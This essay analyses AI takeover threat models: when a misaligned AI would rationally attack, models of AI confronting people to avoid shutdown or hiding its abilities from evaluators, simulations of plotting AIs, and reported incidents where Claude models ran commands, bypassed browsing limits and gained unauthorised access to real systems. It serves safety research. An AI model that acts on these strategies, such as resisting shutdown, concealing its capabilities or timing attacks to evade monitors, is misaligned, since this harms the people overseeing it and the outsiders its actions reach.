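The rule so far describes an AI with nothing to lose, but Carlsmith's conditions for rational takeover-seeking are stricter. The AI must be able to plan, consider takeover among its plans, and carry out the plan it chooses without drifting into another project. It must care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and be useful. Its incentives must also favour takeover over its best peaceful option, despite any inhibitions, such as a reluctance to lie or kill.

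The AI's break-even chance, p₀, is the chance of success at which attempting a takeover is worth as much to it as never trying. It depends on how the AI values takeover, peace and failure. In the earlier example, the AI values success at 100, peace at 60 and failure at 0, so p₀ is 60% if it also values replacement at 0. If it instead values peace at 0 and failure at −100, perhaps because developers would delete everything it cares about, p₀ is 50%.

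What the AI stands to gain from an attempt is now proportional to p − p₀ instead of p, so waiting stops paying when

m·g·p·(1 − p) = h·(p − p₀)

The next table gives illustrative results for the same growth and risk of replacement as before.

| Break-even chance (p₀) | Attempt comes at, if m = 1 | If m = 3 | If m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28% | 76% | 93% |
| 20% | 54% | 82% | 94% |
| 60% | 81% | 92% | 97% |
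| 90% | 96% | 98% | 99% |

Under the raffle rule, raising the break-even chance from 0% to 60% makes the AI wait until its chance of success is about 81%, the same effect as raising m from 1 to almost 4. A gradual curve therefore produces mostly failed attempts only if the AI has little to lose. Treating AI systems well or punishing failure severely would make attempts rarer, and an AI that valued peace more than takeover would never try. But the attempts that still happened would be more likely to succeed.

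### Whether an AI can afford to wait

Some people expect early attempts because they think h would be high. Training might change an AI's goals before it became strong enough to win. Its developers might also apply a new alignment technique, or abandon the model because a competitor had released a better one. If another strange goal replaced the AI's own, people might see little difference, but the AI would lose everything it cared about. The first AI to attempt a takeover might therefore still be worse than people at many tasks.

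Developers usually make AI more powerful by training new models, so an old model's relative power could stop growing or fall as its opponents got better tools. If its growth rate g is zero or negative, waiting can't improve the AI's chances, and it should try immediately or never.

An AI with a low chance of success might still not attempt a takeover. Training might leave its goals alone if it already did well in training for other reasons. It might find a way to protect its goals from training, although this looks very difficult. It might also leave the takeover to a stronger successor with similar goals. An AI with a 28% chance of success would prefer this if the successor had a 76% chance and the AI valued the successor's victory at least 37% as much as its own. An AI that feared replacement could also bargain, ask for legal rights, or publish arguments for its values that would outlast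 it.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* quantifies an AI's incentive to confront people. In its model, an AI earns one unit of reward in each period, and people shut it down with a fixed probability per period. It can remove this risk by confronting them, at a one-time loss of reward. If it values each period at 99% of the one before and the risk of shutdown is 1%, cooperating is worth about 50 units and confronting them is worth 99 minus the loss, so it should confront them if the loss is below about 49. If it values each period at 90% of the one before and the risk is 10%, the limit is only 3.7. Even if confrontation involves no loss, an AI facing a 1% risk should cooperate unless it values each period at more than about 91% of the one before.

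Every confrontation succeeds in this model, so it can't produce failed attempts that serve as warnings. The model also assumes that an AI gains no strength by waiting, so an AI that will ever confront people does so immediately. As an illustrative extension, suppose confrontation lowers the AI's payoff by one unit and sometimes fails, in which case the AI is shut down. The more patient AI then confronts people only if its chance of success is at least 52%. If the risk of shutdown rises from 1% to 10% per period, a 10% chance is enough. Developers who shut down AI systems more readily could therefore provoke attempts that are much more likely to fail.

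The paper also considers what people would do if they understood the AI's incentives. If the AI would lose nothing by confronting them, they have reason to shut it down first, and an AI that knows this has a further reason to strike. Peace is stable only if confrontation would leave the AI worse off. This result assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, which is doubtful if the AI conceals what it wants.

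### Losing control without an attempt

People could also lose out peacefully, which would give them no failed attack to learn from. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a bargain over resources between humans and AI. Each side will accept any agreement that gives it more than it would get if bargaining failed, so humans could accept one that leaves them with less than they had before AI existed.

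In the model, humans have leverage if the AI needs what they supply or if they can harm it. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that humans need 20% of all resources to be as well off as before. An AI that doesn't care about them might still leave them that 20% if it would lose 30% of its output without their cooperation. If it would lose only 10%, it would leave them 20% only if they could also destroy more than 10% of its potential output. Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable.

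Under the timing rule, losing this leverage lowers the break-even chance, because the AI gains less from peace and loses less if it fails. An AI might then attack earlier. But it might also be able to get most of what it wants by demanding better terms, and then it would have no reason to attack.

People who see this coming might halt AI development while they still can. Mohseni shows that a rule of halting whenever AI becomes too capable gives every capable AI, including an aligned one that wants to continue, a reason to hide its ability. If continuing is worth 100 to the AI and evaluators detect concealment 60% of the time, it hides its ability whenever doing so reduces its payoff by less than 40. Catching an AI hiding its ability would then be poor evidence that it was planning a takeover.

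### Why the worst forecaster might attack first

The timing rule assumes that an AI knows its chances. If many AIs are planning takeovers separately and some misjudge their power, the first attempt will probably come from one of the most overconfident.

One published simulation models 1,000 AIs that are all secretly plotting against humanity. Each estimates how many years it must prepare before it is likely to win, for example with 80% odds. The right answer is 10 years, and the estimates average 10 with a standard deviation of 2. Most are therefore reasonably good, but the first attack usually comes at about 3.8 years. With only 10 AIs, it usually comes at about 7.5 years, which is still too early. With three, there is a fair chance, one in eight by the normal distribution, that the first attack comes on time.

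In a second version, developers release the AIs over five years. The preparation an AI needs falls from 10 years to one as models improve, and the standard deviation of the estimates falls from three years to one. Across 10,000 runs, the median first attack comes after 1.7 years and is 7.6 years too early. Developers release the weak models first, and those with the worst estimates attack before the strong models arrive.

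The result depends on how hard takeover is at the beginning. In a version that lasts 50 years, the first models need 100 years of preparation, and even the overconfident ones are still preparing when much better models appear. The first attack then comes from an AI that judged its chances correctly. If the first models need 70 years instead of 100, the first attack is premature again.

A steep contest function can also produce failed attempts that serve as warnings. Suppose an AI's relative power doubles every year and, under either rule, it would have an 80% chance of winning after 10 years. If it attacks at 3.8 years, its chance is about 5% under the raffle rule and about 1 in 100,000 under the steeper curve with m = 3. A steep curve makes well-judged attempts more likely to succeed, but an attempt made far too early is almost certain to fail.

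### Objections to the simulation

A gradual curve might produce no warnings if AIs were so cautious that even an overconfident one would win. If they all waited until they thought they had a 99.999% chance of winning, one that greatly overestimated its chances might still have good odds. The simulation's author replies that some AIs would probably be less cautious than others, and that none could wait forever, because people might discover it or a rival might destroy it. An AI that valued victory enough might accept a one-in-a-million chance.

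The AIs might also coordinate, and the competent ones could restrain or destroy the reckless ones. The author doubts that thousands of AIs with different training would trust each other enough. Any of them might act foolishly or gain by betraying the plan, and people might discover a conspiracy of that size. This argument is weaker if a few companies train most of the AIs and those AIs have similar goals.

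Correlation between copies is a more serious problem. The simulation gives every AI an independent error, but copies of one model would probably make similar mistakes. If the errors of 1,000 AIs had a correlation of 0.9, for example, the first attack would come after about eight years on average, instead of fewer than four. If every AI made exactly the same estimate, there would be no early outlier, and they might all attack together. Models from different companies would still add some variety to the estimates.

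Developers' precautions also affect which attempt people see first. Precautions will probably stop weak models most easily, so the first attempt to get past them might come from an AI strong enough to win. Precautions are still worth taking, since each attempt they prevent might have succeeded, but they could remove the failures that people were relying on as a warning.

### Strong and weak warning shots

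Around the time of GPT-3, an early large language model, two AI safety researchers debated what kinds of warning to expect. They distinguished strong warning shots, in which an AI tries and fails to take over the world, from weaker ones, such as an AI lying to its users or embezzling money.

One of them estimated the chance of each kind of incident. The estimates assume that AI improves without sudden jumps, and that AI systems capable of causing the incident are doing a significant amount of work before anyone has solved the underlying problem.

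| Kind of incident | Example | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, with some real damage | A cleaning robot knowingly hides dust under a rug | 95% |
| Moderate, comparable to a crime | An AI that runs a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major | An AI blows up a building and hides its plan from everyone | 60% |
| Strong | An AI tries and fails to take over the world | 20% |

The 20% mostly reflected a reluctance to rule anything out. It excludes attempts that other AIs defeat, because people would already have lost meaningful control in such a world.

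The other researcher also expected weak warning shots but thought they would make companies and governments only moderately more careful. A failed takeover would make them much more careful, but an AI capable of trying would wait until it could succeed, as sailors planning a mutiny would. The first researcher replied that lesser incidents could also make people much more careful, unless they were already being very careful. The two therefore disagreed mainly about how people would react.

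The timing rule partly supports each of them. If m·g is much larger than h, an AI that judges its chances well will wait until it is likely to win, even though its power grows smoothly. If h is large or the AI has little to lose, it will make an attempt even when it is unlikely to win. A lesser crime can also be worth attempting long before a takeover is. An AI might have a 90% chance of stealing money when it has a 1% chance of taking over the world, and it might lose much less if caught stealing than if caught attempting a takeover.

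Small failures can also be useful without alarming the public. Mohseni models a population of AIs in which misaligned variants spread because they keep resources that aligned ones would leave to humans. The misaligned variants die out only if the expected sanction is larger than that advantage. Suppose aligned variants leave humans 20% of their resources, and monitors catch half of the misaligned ones. If the monitors take 30% of each caught variant's resources, the expected loss is 15% and misaligned variants spread, but if they take 80%, the expected loss is 40% and those variants die out.

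If the monitors come from the AI population, the second result holds only while fewer than half of the AIs are misaligned. Catching small offences could therefore prevent larger ones, but monitors that catch only the clumsiest offenders might let the best-concealed ones multiply.

### Whether people would recognise a failed attempt

A failed attempt is a useful warning only if people notice it, recognise it as a takeover attempt and respond effectively. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people notice 70% of failed attempts, recognise half of those, and respond effectively to half of the ones they recognise. Under the raffle rule, where the AI attacks with a 28% chance of success, the first attempt then has only a 13% chance of failing and prompting an effective response, about half its chance of succeeding.

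Recent incidents at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, were not takeover attempts, but they give some evidence about how people notice and respond to misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have submitted, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

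In one case, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it reported in July and September.

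In those more serious incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one model uploaded a malicious software package and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

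The search for these incidents shows how easily people can miss one. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January, which Anthropic found only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic overlooked the fourth incident for months even though it had the full records and the models were probably not trying to hide, so an AI that deliberately concealed a failed attempt could be harder to catch.

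Testers sometimes gave models internet access deliberately, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it tested Claude Mythos 5. This was the institute's normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

These cases are good evidence that AI systems sometimes exceed their instructions in ways that affect outsiders. They can't be used to estimate the contest function, because no model was trying to gain lasting control. They are also weak evidence about motives, since a model that believed it was in a simulation might attack a website because the test required it. If such an incident were equally likely whether or not a model wanted power, it should not change the estimated probability that the model wanted power, but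 if it were twice as likely from a model that did, an estimate of 10% should rise to about 18%.

### Whether people would act in time

In response to the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a model's action if the model aggressively probes or tries to escape its testing environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut live web access for internal evaluations. IANS reports that the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems. So even incidents with little impact can lead to new precautions within months. These responses don't establish whether a company or government would accept a much more expensive measure, such as a long pause in development.

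Weak incidents could also make people complacent. The most overconfident AIs might be bad at attacking as well as forecasting, and a laughable failure could persuade people that AI poses no serious threat. A series of increasingly capable attacks would be harder to dismiss, but it would also give the later AIs more chances to win.

A steeper curve makes a failed first attempt less likely and leaves less time to respond if one occurs. Suppose an AI attacks with a 28% chance of success under the raffle rule and fails, and relative power keeps doubling every year while people debate what to do. Two years later, a similar attempt would have a 61% chance of success. If m is 3, the first AI attacks with a 76% chance of success, and an attempt two years after its failure would have a 99.5% chance.

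A strong response could also provoke the remaining AIs to attack sooner, because they have less reason to wait if they expect people to find and shut them down soon. In the basic timing rule with m at 3, a crackdown that raises h from 0.5 to 2 lowers the chance of success at which an AI attacks from 76% to 4%. Most of the resulting attempts might fail, but several could come at once. Developers would therefore have good reason to restrict what their AI systems can access before announcing a wider search for other plotting AIs.
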